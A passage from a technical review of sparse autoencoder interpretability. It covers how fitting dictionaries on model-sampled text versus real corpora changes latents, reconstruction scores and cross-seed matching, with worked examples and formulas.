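| Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On text unfamiliar to it, each SAE activated more latents than the other SAE and still left about a third more of the variance unexplained. The scores are averages over only 20 examples of 2,048 tokens each, but both SAEs show the same pattern.

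Kissane and colleagues used the refusal direction to see what the Pile SAE was missing. They calculated this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, as the difference between the two groups' average activations at the final token. They then ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on the two groups, and tried to rebuild the direction as a weighted sum of the top few. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

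The latents also differed. The two highest-ranked latents in the chat SAE fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the highest-ranked latent often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, and the next one fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The chat SAE's refusal latent was more useful for steering the model.

Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of harmful requests in the Pile. The Pile has plenty of text that mentions harmful things, so a latent for harm in general is more useful there than a latent for harmful requests. They also fitted SAEs on the base version of the model, and the one fitted on chats reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE fitted on the Pile. The choice of text therefore mattered more here than the choice of model version, so the model's own training cannot be the only thing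 that determines which concepts get latents.

An SAE fitted only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens with no replies, also rebuilt the direction better than the Pile SAE did. Real prompts may therefore matter more than the model's replies, at least for a direction measured at the end of the prompt.

The study covers one small model and one SAE per dataset, and does not vary the random seed or sparsity. The chat replies came from many different models, so the study compares two real corpora and does not test Qwen's own text. Kissane and colleagues suggest that replies from Qwen might work even better, but they did not try this. The test also favours the chat SAE, because the direction comes from chat instructions. Web text and chats probably differ much more than a base model's samples differ from its pretraining text, so the gap found here is not a reliable estimate for that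 case.

### Later evidence on changing the text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small. It counts a latent as matched if its similarity to the closest decoder direction in another dictionary passes a set threshold. When only the seed changed, 55% to 83% of latents had a match, depending on dictionary width. When the dataset changed, 29% had a match between the Pile and RedPajama, which are both broad collections, and only 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories. Changing the architecture or sparsity gave 33% to 60%. The dataset had the largest effect of the training choices tested.

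TinyStories is the closest of these datasets to model-sampled text, because language models wrote its short children's stories. Its vocabulary is deliberately small, however, so it probably exaggerates the effect of using a base model's free-running samples. Since the figure for two broad real corpora is 29%, a dictionary fitted on samples could match a real-text dictionary poorly even if the samples were no worse than another web corpus.

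The latents that vary from seed to seed are mostly rare. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and responded mainly to uncommon surface patterns in the text. The frequency argument predicts something like this, because features near the cut-off are about equally useful, so small chance differences in training can determine which of them get latents. Some of the rare latents that disappear after a change of text would have disappeared with a new seed anyway, and only a seed comparison can show how many.

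Ghosh and colleagues came closer to testing frequency alone, because they kept the text and the number of tokens the same and changed only which activations the SAE saw. They compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen and so makes unusual activations more common than they are in the text. On Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens, the activations selected by farthest-point sampling were on average 29% larger than those in the full stream, while random sampling caused no shift.

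The SAEs fitted on this skewed selection reconstructed activations less well, but in 79% of comparisons their latents scored higher on automated explanations of the kind Heap and colleagues tested. Latents that are easy to explain are therefore weak evidence that sampled text resembles the real corpus.

### What happens to spare latents

Narrow fitting text can cause the opposite problem from the one in the worked example. It contains fewer features, so some latents are left over after the common features are covered. In the comments on the Qwen study, one of its authors guesses that a very narrow dataset would cause more feature splitting, because an SAE of the same width could use its spare capacity to learn niche combinations.

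The incentive is the same as in the colour-and-shape example. Giving each combination its own latent halves the number active at once, but it takes more latents. Text that covers only ten subjects in eight tones of voice needs 18 latents if subjects and tones have separate ones, and 80 if every combination, such as "cheerful cooking", has its own. On a broad corpus, the extra 62 latents would probably reduce the loss more by covering other features. If the text has few other features, the best use for the extra latents is to represent combinations.

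*C$^{2}$R* (2026) analyses the same incentive for two latents. When reconstruction was equally good, both the usual penalty on the sum of activations and the TopK rule strictly favoured split or mixed latents over the ideal decomposition. Both apply their sparsity constraint one token at a time, so neither rewards a latent for meaning the same thing across the whole text.

The choice of text also affects whether a researcher notices a split. In a model by Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, one dictionary has a broad latent and another divides the same activations among several narrow ones. If a narrow latent covers a share *s* of the broad latent's energy, meaning its average squared activation, the similarity of their activation patterns is

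$$\rho = \sqrt{s}$$

Suppose the broad latent fires on questions and the narrow one only on correctly spelled questions. If correctly spelled questions account for 98% of the energy in the samples, the similarity is 0.99 and the latents look identical. If they account for half the energy in the real corpus, the similarity there is 0.71. The dictionaries are the same in both cases, so a comparison that uses only sampled text can miss a split that matters on real text.

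### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

Absorption is a related failure in which a latent for a general concept stops firing on some text that contains the concept, because a more specific latent fires instead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a specific feature that occurs only alongside a general one. Letting the specific feature sometimes occur without the general one shows how absorption depends on the fitting text.

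In a simple example, the general feature is legal writing, the specific feature is Latin phrases, and the dictionary has two latents to cover them. The features have perpendicular directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each with strength 1. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction and activates both on a Latin phrase in a contract. An absorbing dictionary has one latent for $w_1$ and one for $w_1+w_2$, and activates only the latter on that phrase. It therefore uses one fewer activation each time the two features occur together, which reduces the sparsity penalty by λ.

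The absorbing dictionary does worse on Latin phrases outside legal writing. The closest it can get to $w_2$ alone is half of $w_1+w_2$, which leaves a squared error of ½. If the two features occur together with frequency $p_{both}$ and Latin occurs alone with frequency $p_{alone}$, absorption lowers the loss whenever

$$\lambda\,p_{both} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{alone}$$

With λ = 0.1, the absorbing dictionary is better if Latin occurs less than a fifth as often outside legal writing as inside it. If a real corpus has 100 Latin phrases per million tokens in legal writing and 50 elsewhere, in prayers and species names, the faithful dictionary is better. If the model's samples have 100 in legal writing but only 10 elsewhere, the absorbing dictionary is better, even though the samples contain both features and sometimes contain them apart.

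On the real corpus, the absorbing dictionary's latent for legal writing does not fire on any Latin phrase in a contract, and its other latent fires at half strength on prayers. According to the survey, an absorbed latent can still look precise in its strongest examples, because the failure is in the places where it does not fire.

More text from the same source does not change this trade-off, because only the proportions matter. Consistent with this, Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption did not fall steadily as they increased the fitting text from 5 million to 500 million tokens, and that SAEs fitted on less text often did better.

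Correlations in the text can also change a latent's direction while leaving it active. In toy models from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which is mainly about the harm from a badly chosen L0, latents picked up a positive component of features that were positively correlated with their own, and a negative component of features that were negatively correlated. They did not pick up uncorrelated features. If a model's medical texts are nearly always polite, for example, a medical latent fitted on them could include some politeness. The latent would still respond to medicine in real text, but the strength of its response would also depend on the tone.

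### Adding the missing text

If frequency decides which features get latents, adding text about a topic should produce more latents for it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for features related to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even an SAE with 34 million latents had few such features, and the most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers mixed synthetic text on the topic into the fitting data, the latent that best predicted harmful biological prompts was specifically about modifying pathogens.

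The update calls this result preliminary and gives no numbers, but it shows that generated text can bring out latents that a very wide dictionary had missed. That is encouraging for anyone who fits dictionaries on sampled text. Under the rule from the Claude dictionaries, making a concept 100 times more common would reduce the width needed to include it by a factor of about 100. But in a dictionary of fixed width, each latent added for one topic leaves one fewer for the others, so oversampling works best when the researcher already knows which topics matter.

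A more drastic option is to fit a dictionary only on the domain of interest. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this with clinical text on Gemma-2-9b and compared the results with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for that model. The paper examined the reconstruction error, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. If a linear function of the activation can predict this error, the error probably still contains directions that the dictionary could have learned. The clinical SAEs left less of this predictable error than the general ones, across several widths and levels of sparsity. This replicates the benefit of matching the text to the domain in a much larger model than Qwen1.5 0.5B, although the two sets of SAEs differed in training pipeline as well as text.

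A narrow dictionary has to learn general features such as grammar again, which uses up latents. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by keeping the general SAE and fitting a second one on its errors, using text from the new domain. If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation *x*, the second SAE learns to predict the error $x-\hat{x}$. Adding its output $\hat{e}$ gives

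$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE has no reason to relearn what the general one already reconstructs well, so its latents should represent what was missing.

Earlier tests on Gemma 2B used textbooks in subjects such as biology, physics and mathematics. They compared this method with continuing to train the general SAE on the textbooks and with training a small SAE on them from scratch. Both alternatives preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the second SAE did. But continued training barely changed the general SAE's latents, and the same texts still activated them most strongly, so it improved reconstruction without yielding new features. The second SAE's latents were rarer in web text and less similar to existing ones. People who scored latents without knowing their source also rated the second SAE's latents as more specific to the subject than those of the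 SAE trained from scratch.

This suggests that a researcher could fit the main dictionary on many model samples, then fit a small second one on the errors the first makes on whatever real text is available. The textbook datasets had only 1 to 10 million tokens each, so the real corpus might not need to be large. However, none of these experiments started from a dictionary fitted on a model's own samples, and the errors of such a dictionary could be harder to learn from.

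### Reading the same direction on different text

The choice of text also matters when a researcher interprets a latent. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron.

Any one of three datasets would have supported a confident interpretation of neuron 221 in the last layer, but the interpretations would have differed. On questions from the website Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles. On passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. On novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

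Other neurons showed the same effect. Human annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets, but the patterns changed with the dataset. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in activation space produced the same illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to come from one small cluster and share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. The researchers also suspect that annotators sometimes saw patterns that were not there.

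The experiment used one activation per sentence in an older kind of model, and it did not test SAE latents. Sparse latents may be less vulnerable than neurons and random directions because they are inactive on most text. They are not immune, since Dorrell found one that fires on beaches in web text and on indentation in code. The risk with model-sampled text is that a latent exists in both dictionaries and has the right direction, but is named from examples that show only a small part of what it responds to.

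Some interpretations did hold across datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs in any single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so a few directions seem to have a consistent meaning. Researchers can only identify them by checking several kinds of text. For a dictionary fitted on the model's own samples, at least one of those kinds should be text that the model did not write.

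## Measuring reconstruction on the real corpus

Scoring a dictionary also requires real text. The most useful test is to fit one dictionary on the model's samples and another on the real corpus, then score each on held-out text from both sources.

### The comparison grid

Both dictionaries should have the same design, width, sparsity and number of fitting tokens. The table below compares the SAE from the earlier invented example with one fitted on web text, whose scores are also invented.

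| Fitted on | FVU, held-out samples | FVU, held-out web text |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Web text | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The SAE fitted on samples does worse on web text by 0.10, but most of that has nothing to do with transfer. Even the SAE fitted on web text only reaches 0.26 there, so 0.06 of the difference arises because web text is harder to reconstruct. The other 0.04 is the cost of fitting on samples. If $\theta_P$ is the dictionary fitted on samples, $\theta_Q$ the one fitted on the real corpus, and $R_P$ and $R_Q$ their errors on each kind of text, then

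$$R_Q(\theta_P)-R_P(\theta_P)=\underbrace{R_Q(\theta_Q)-R_P(\theta_P)}_{\text{harder text}}+\underbrace{R_Q(\theta_P)-R_Q(\theta_Q)}_{\text{transfer cost}}$$

The dictionary fitted on real text sets the ceiling for reconstruction because its training minimised error on that kind of text. Another dictionary of the same design should beat it there only by chance, and training with a few extra seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The real-text dictionary's latents need not be better in other ways.

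We can't judge transfer from a score on sampled text alone. The SAE fitted on samples would have an FVU of 0.20 on sampled text whether its FVU on web text were 0.27 or 0.60.

A baseline helps to judge whether a transfer gap is large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, baselines with partly random components explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained dictionaries. If the same difference of 0.06 applied to the invented example, a transfer gap of 0.04 would cancel two thirds of the benefit of learning the directions. Fitting a third dictionary on a different real corpus also helps, because it shows how much reconstruction worsens with an ordinary change of text.

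Cho and colleagues built a grid of this kind for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and three LLaMA models. For each model, they fitted separate TopK SAEs, with the same width, K and number of tokens, on the model's own samples, on the Pile and on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. They scored every SAE on those three corpora and on OpenWebText and TinyStories. The reconstruction scores come from a single seed. The earlier comparison of the Pile with chat logs has the same form but uses two real corpora.

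Dictionaries are harder to match on sparsity than on width, because a JumpReLU SAE can activate more latents on real text than on samples. The extra latents improve its reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at several sparsity levels and plotted the increase in loss against L0. Plotting this curve for each dictionary on the real corpus lets us compare them at the same L0.

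Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that it starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. If the sampled texts are shorter than the real ones, a larger share of their tokens falls in these early, low-error positions, so the sampled and real test sequences should be the same length.

Judging by Ghosh and colleagues' results, a researcher with little real text can fit both dictionaries on 5 million tokens and still get a meaningful reconstruction grid.

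### How the scores mislead

Cross-entropy recovered can look high even for a poor reconstruction because its baseline is the loss with the activation deleted. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on this measure for GPT-4. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper recommends reporting this equivalent compute instead. For a model with public training checkpoints, such as Pythia, researchers can estimate it by finding the checkpoint whose loss on the real corpus matches the model's loss with the reconstruction in place.

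Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text. A reconstruction could preserve that probability while changing all the others. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction would detect those changes.

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's predictions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that SAE reconstructions change predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction. But real activations vary more in some directions than in others. When Lee and Heimersheim drew random directions with the same covariance as real activations, the effect was generally close to that of the SAE errors, though this varied by layer. The same comparison would suit a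 dictionary fitted on the model's samples, with the covariance taken from the real corpus. If the dictionary's errors change predictions more than these random ones do, it is probably missing directions that the model relies on.

FVU can hide large errors when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, mainly because of a few enormous activation values. Dictionaries reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the error on everything else is therefore

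$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For a model with $w_1 = 0.999$, dictionaries that miss 30% and 45% of the remaining variance would have total FVUs of 0.0003 and 0.00045, so both would appear to explain nearly everything. Computing FVU after removing the dominant direction from the activations and the reconstructions solves this problem.

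L0, the average number of latents active per token, can rise while the error barely changes, because a dictionary with no latent for a feature can sometimes approximate it with several others. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to the input of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the number of different latents active in a sequence grew almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. L0 may not have grown as fast, since it is averaged per token.

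A higher L0 does not always mean that features are missing, because stronger activations can push more latents over a fixed threshold. Gupte and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed value *z* that counts as active when its size exceeds a threshold τ:

$$P(|z|>\tau)=2\,\Phi(-\tau/\sigma)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of *z* and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 2 and a variance of 1, *z* is active 4.6% of the time. Raising the variance to 1.5 increases that to 10.2%, although no direction has changed. Comparing the typical size of the activations in the two corpora helps distinguish these explanations.

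### Rare contexts

Averages also hide failures on uncommon text. Suppose legal text makes up 2% of a corpus, and a dictionary has an FVU of 0.60 on legal text and 0.25 on everything else. If both kinds of text have the same variance, the overall FVU is 0.257. Few researchers would investigate a difference of 0.007, even though the dictionary leaves 60% of the variance in legal text unexplained.

The problem goes beyond topics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features with realistically uneven frequencies. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK recovered 43%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger artificial dataset and found that one design improved its reconstruction by exploiting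 the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features.

Real models show a similar dependence on frequency. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that a public SAE for GPT-2 small reconstructed the activations of individual tokens with more error when the tokens were rarer in OpenWebText. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the SAE's latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens. Text sampled from a model contains fewer rare words than real text, so a dictionary fitted on it could do even worse on those words.

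It is therefore worth breaking the error down by domain and token rarity, both measured on the real corpus. Some text is hard for any dictionary, so the error in each group needs comparing with that of the dictionary fitted on real text. Lieberum and colleagues scored their SAEs on separate parts of the Pile and got the best results on formulaic mathematics problems and the worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect that this is because the fitting text was mostly English. Without a dictionary fitted on more multilingual text, it is hard to know how much of the gap better fitting text would close.

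*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as small ones. This suggests a first test that takes little compute: run the grid with narrow dictionaries and look for groups of tokens whose reconstruction error rises unusually sharply when the dictionary is transferred. It also means a wider dictionary may not help with the hardest contexts. But these SAEs were all fitted on the same text, so the pattern may not hold for gaps caused by a change of text.

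Researchers can test more directly whether under-sampling causes the errors by grouping tokens according to how much rarer they are in the samples than in the real corpus. If it does, the extra reconstruction error on real text should rise with the shortfall. Token frequency is an imperfect guide because a common word can appear in a rare context. Dooms and Wilhelm found a weaker effect for pairs of tokens than for single tokens. Small groups give noisy results, and researchers can estimate the noise by resampling whole documents.

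### A model trained on its own output

In a November 2026 study, Gupte and colleagues tested how well dictionaries work as a model's activations drift. They sampled about 5 million tokens each from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, trained each model on its own output, and repeated the process with the newly trained model for five generations. They also trained a control copy of each model in the same way on fresh text from the Pile. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of synthetic text from the effect of further training.

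By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. SAEs fitted on the original models also got steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on their own output, relative to the controls. In Pythia, this happened for three SAE designs and three widths, and reconstruction worsened most for the widest dictionary. In Gemma, the decline was slight at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19.

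Gupte and colleagues then fine-tuned the original SAEs on each new model's activations. This removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models, although some excess L0 remained, especially for JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as its topic or programming language, from an SAE's latents. The probes covered 35 tasks and used either the one, two or five most relevant latents, or all of them. In Pythia, probes on all the latents stayed close to the control throughout. Probes on the top few got worse over the generations, especially those using a single latent, and fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this. The information was still there but had spread over more latents.

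Gemma did not show the same lasting damage. Its probes on a few latents got worse mainly at the middle layer, and fine-tuning repaired much of that. Tests that switched off selected latents gave mixed results in both models. Each sequence of models had only one training run, so it is hard to know whether the difference between Pythia and Gemma would recur. Gemma's training also used low-precision numbers that can round small updates to zero, which may have weakened its training.

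Gupte and colleagues computed the reconstruction scores on the same real corpus, OpenWebText, at every generation, so the model changed but the evaluation text did not. When a dictionary fitted on a model's samples is tested on real text, the text changes and the model stays the same, so the study is only indirect evidence about that case. It shows that a dictionary can fail when activations move away from the ones it was fitted on, and that good reconstruction can return without equally useful latents. Its numbers do not measure how far a model's samples are from real text.

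### The cost of a stale dictionary

Gupte and colleagues explain the reconstruction results with a simplified dictionary that has no sparsity. It keeps *k* perpendicular directions, which are the columns of a matrix *W*, and discards the rest of the activation. The reconstruction of an activation *x* is $Px$, where $P=WW^\top$. If the activations have an average of zero and covariance Σ, the expected error is

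$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-Px\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,[x^\top(I-P)x]=\text{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma]$$

The first step works because $I-P$ is a projection, so applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The trace is smallest when $P$ keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance.

Let $P_0$ be the best projection for the original model and $P_t$ the best for the model at generation *t*, whose activations have covariance $\Sigma_t$. The frozen dictionary's error minus the refitted dictionary's error is

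$$\text{tr}[(I-P_0)\Sigma_t]-\text{tr}[(I-P_t)\Sigma_t]=\text{tr}[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t]\ge 0$$

This is the cost of using a stale dictionary. It can't be negative, because $P_t$ is the best projection for $\Sigma_t$.

Suppose the new activations have two dimensions, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary can keep one direction. The best choice is the axis with variance 4, which leaves an error of 1. A stale direction at an angle φ to that axis captures a variance of $4\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi$, so the extra cost is

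$$4-(4\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi)=3\sin^2\varphi$$

At 30 degrees, the extra error is 0.75, which raises the total from 1 to 1.75. If the activations grow but the directions with the most variance stay the same, the best dictionary also stays the same. The error increases, but refitting would not reduce it.

The same formula covers a change of text if $P_0$ comes from the samples and $P_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ come from the real corpus. It then gives the transfer cost in the grid for this simplified dictionary. This cost can be positive even if the directions don't rotate. For example, if two axes have variances 4 and 1 in the samples but 1 and 2 in the real corpus, a dictionary that keeps one axis will keep the wrong one, and the transfer cost is 1. In the same way, features that are common in the samples can displace features that matter more in real text.

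Fine-tuning removes the extra reconstruction error by moving the dictionary towards the best one for the new activations. This matches the recovery in Pythia and Gemma, and suggests that fine-tuning on some real text could restore the reconstruction quality of a dictionary fitted on the model's own samples. But real SAEs are not linear and usually have more latents than dimensions, so the formula explains the mechanism without predicting the size of the effect.

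### Equal reconstruction with different latents

The simplified dictionary also shows why repairing the reconstruction need not repair the latents. Replace *W* with $W'=WQ$, where *Q* is any rotation of the *k* latents. Since $QQ^\top=I$, the projection is unchanged:

$$W'W'^\top=WQQ^\top W^\top=WW^\top$$

Every activation therefore has exactly the same reconstruction as before. The latents have changed, though, from $z=W^\top x$ to $z'=Q^\top z$.

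With two latents, take a rotation of 45 degrees:

$$Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad z'_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Suppose $z_1$ is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, while $z_2$ is 2 or −2 depending on some unrelated property. There are four equally common cases:

| Text | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z'_1$ | $z'_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
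| French | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| French | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Other | −1 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Other | −1 | −2 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Before the rotation, $z_1$ alone identifies French perfectly. Afterwards, the best threshold on either latent alone is right in only three cases out of four. A probe that uses both latents can still compute $z'_1-z'_2=\sqrt2\,z_1$ and identify French every time. Pythia's probes showed the same pattern, doing worse with only the top few latents but losing almost nothing when they used all of them. Reconstruction error would not reveal such a rotation, but this doesn't prove that Pythia's latents rotated.

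Sparsity limits this freedom when the two features seldom occur together. The original latents are then usually active one at a time, whereas the rotation activates both whenever either feature is present, so a sparse dictionary favours the original latents. In the example, both latents are active on every text, so the rotation leaves L0 at 2.

Delisle and Tan's experiments show that a TopK SAE can still represent the dominant direction in different ways, using either one latent or several whose other components cancel out. SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds learned different combinations. On average, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most increased the model's loss had no close match in another run. Penalizing the size of the latents' activations raised the share with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less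 than 1%, so the usual scores would not have distinguished the reproducible latents from the arbitrary ones.

Latents can also keep changing after reconstruction stops improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained dictionaries on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Researchers comparing the latents of two dictionaries may need to train both well past the point where the loss stops falling.

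## Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. A researcher has to pair up the latents before checking whether a dictionary fitted on samples learned the same ones as a dictionary fitted on real text.

### Pairing by direction

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors. For latent *i* of dictionary A and latent *j* of dictionary B, with decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it is

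$$S_{ij}=\frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Best-match pairing gives each latent in A the most similar latent in B, and several latents in A can end up with the same partner. One-to-one pairing uses each latent only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If π(*i*) is the partner of latent *i*, the shared feature ratio is the share of A's *N* latents whose similarity to their partner reaches a threshold τ, usually 0.7:

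$$\text{SFR}=\frac{|\{i : S_{i\,\pi(i)}\ge\tau\}|}{N}$$

The two methods can give different results. In this invented example, dictionary A was fitted on sampled text and has two latents for questions, while dictionary B was fitted on web text and has one.

| | B1: questions | B2: dates | B3: French |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: polite questions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2: exam questions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
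| A3: French | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Under best match, all three latents in A have a partner in B above 0.7, so the ratio is 100%. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15, but A2 and B2 reach only 0.30, so the ratio is 67%. Best match also gives 67% if it starts from B, because nothing in A resembles B's latent for dates. Starting from the real-text dictionary is therefore the better way to find features that the samples missed.

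The Hungarian algorithm can also split a pair that meets the 0.7 threshold, because it maximises total similarity rather than the number of pairs above the threshold. Suppose one latent has similarities of 0.72 and 0.60 to two candidates, and another has 0.65 and 0.10 to the same two. The algorithm chooses 0.60 + 0.65 over 0.72 + 0.10, so neither pair reaches 0.7.

Best match and the Hungarian algorithm usually agree when two dictionaries differ only in their random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 97.8%. Best match also takes much less time and memory. The research group EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on 131,000 latents. The methods may agree less often when the dictionaries are fitted on different text, so it is worth computing both at moderate widths.

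EleutherAI chose the threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents that had different partners when matched by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and unrelated directions almost never come that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random and found no pair that reached 0.7.

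Published figures often use different definitions. Cho and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, while the study of seeds also requires the encoder vectors to agree. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) averages the cosine over all one-to-one pairs and gets about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This average differs from the share of latents that match. In the three-latent example, the average is 0.72 and the shared ratio is 0.67. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting the average best match, the share of best matches above 0.7 and the stricter shared ratio.

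### How much two seeds agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their latents when they had 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% when they had about 33,000 on Pythia-160M. So if two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, one trained on sampled text and one on real text, shared 30% of their latents, the change of text might have had no effect.

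A latent without a partner can still be meaningful. One latent in the Pythia experiment fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched to in the other SAE was only 0.10. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

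Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU ones at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues later measured how often each latent reappears across many seeds, using GPT-2 and 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
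| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst, so choosing a design for its stability has a price.

Dictionary width matters at least as much. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of latents across seeds in dictionaries of 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest dictionaries also had twice as many latents active at a time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary with 15 latents reached 93.3%.

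The share of latents that recur across seeds also depends on the number of active latents and the length of training. Lim and colleagues trained three seeds of a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents recurred in all three at K = 64, but only 3% did at K = 256, where most latents had almost stopped firing. At K = 64, excluding latents that recurred in only one other run, the share that recurred in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents almost never reappeared in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting. A seed baseline measured for one design, width or training length therefore can't be used for another.

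### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of 1. This removes some of the freedom that lets different runs reach different solutions, and on Gemma 2 2B it made decoder vectors from different seeds more similar. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, its reconstruction was close to that of an ordinary SAE.

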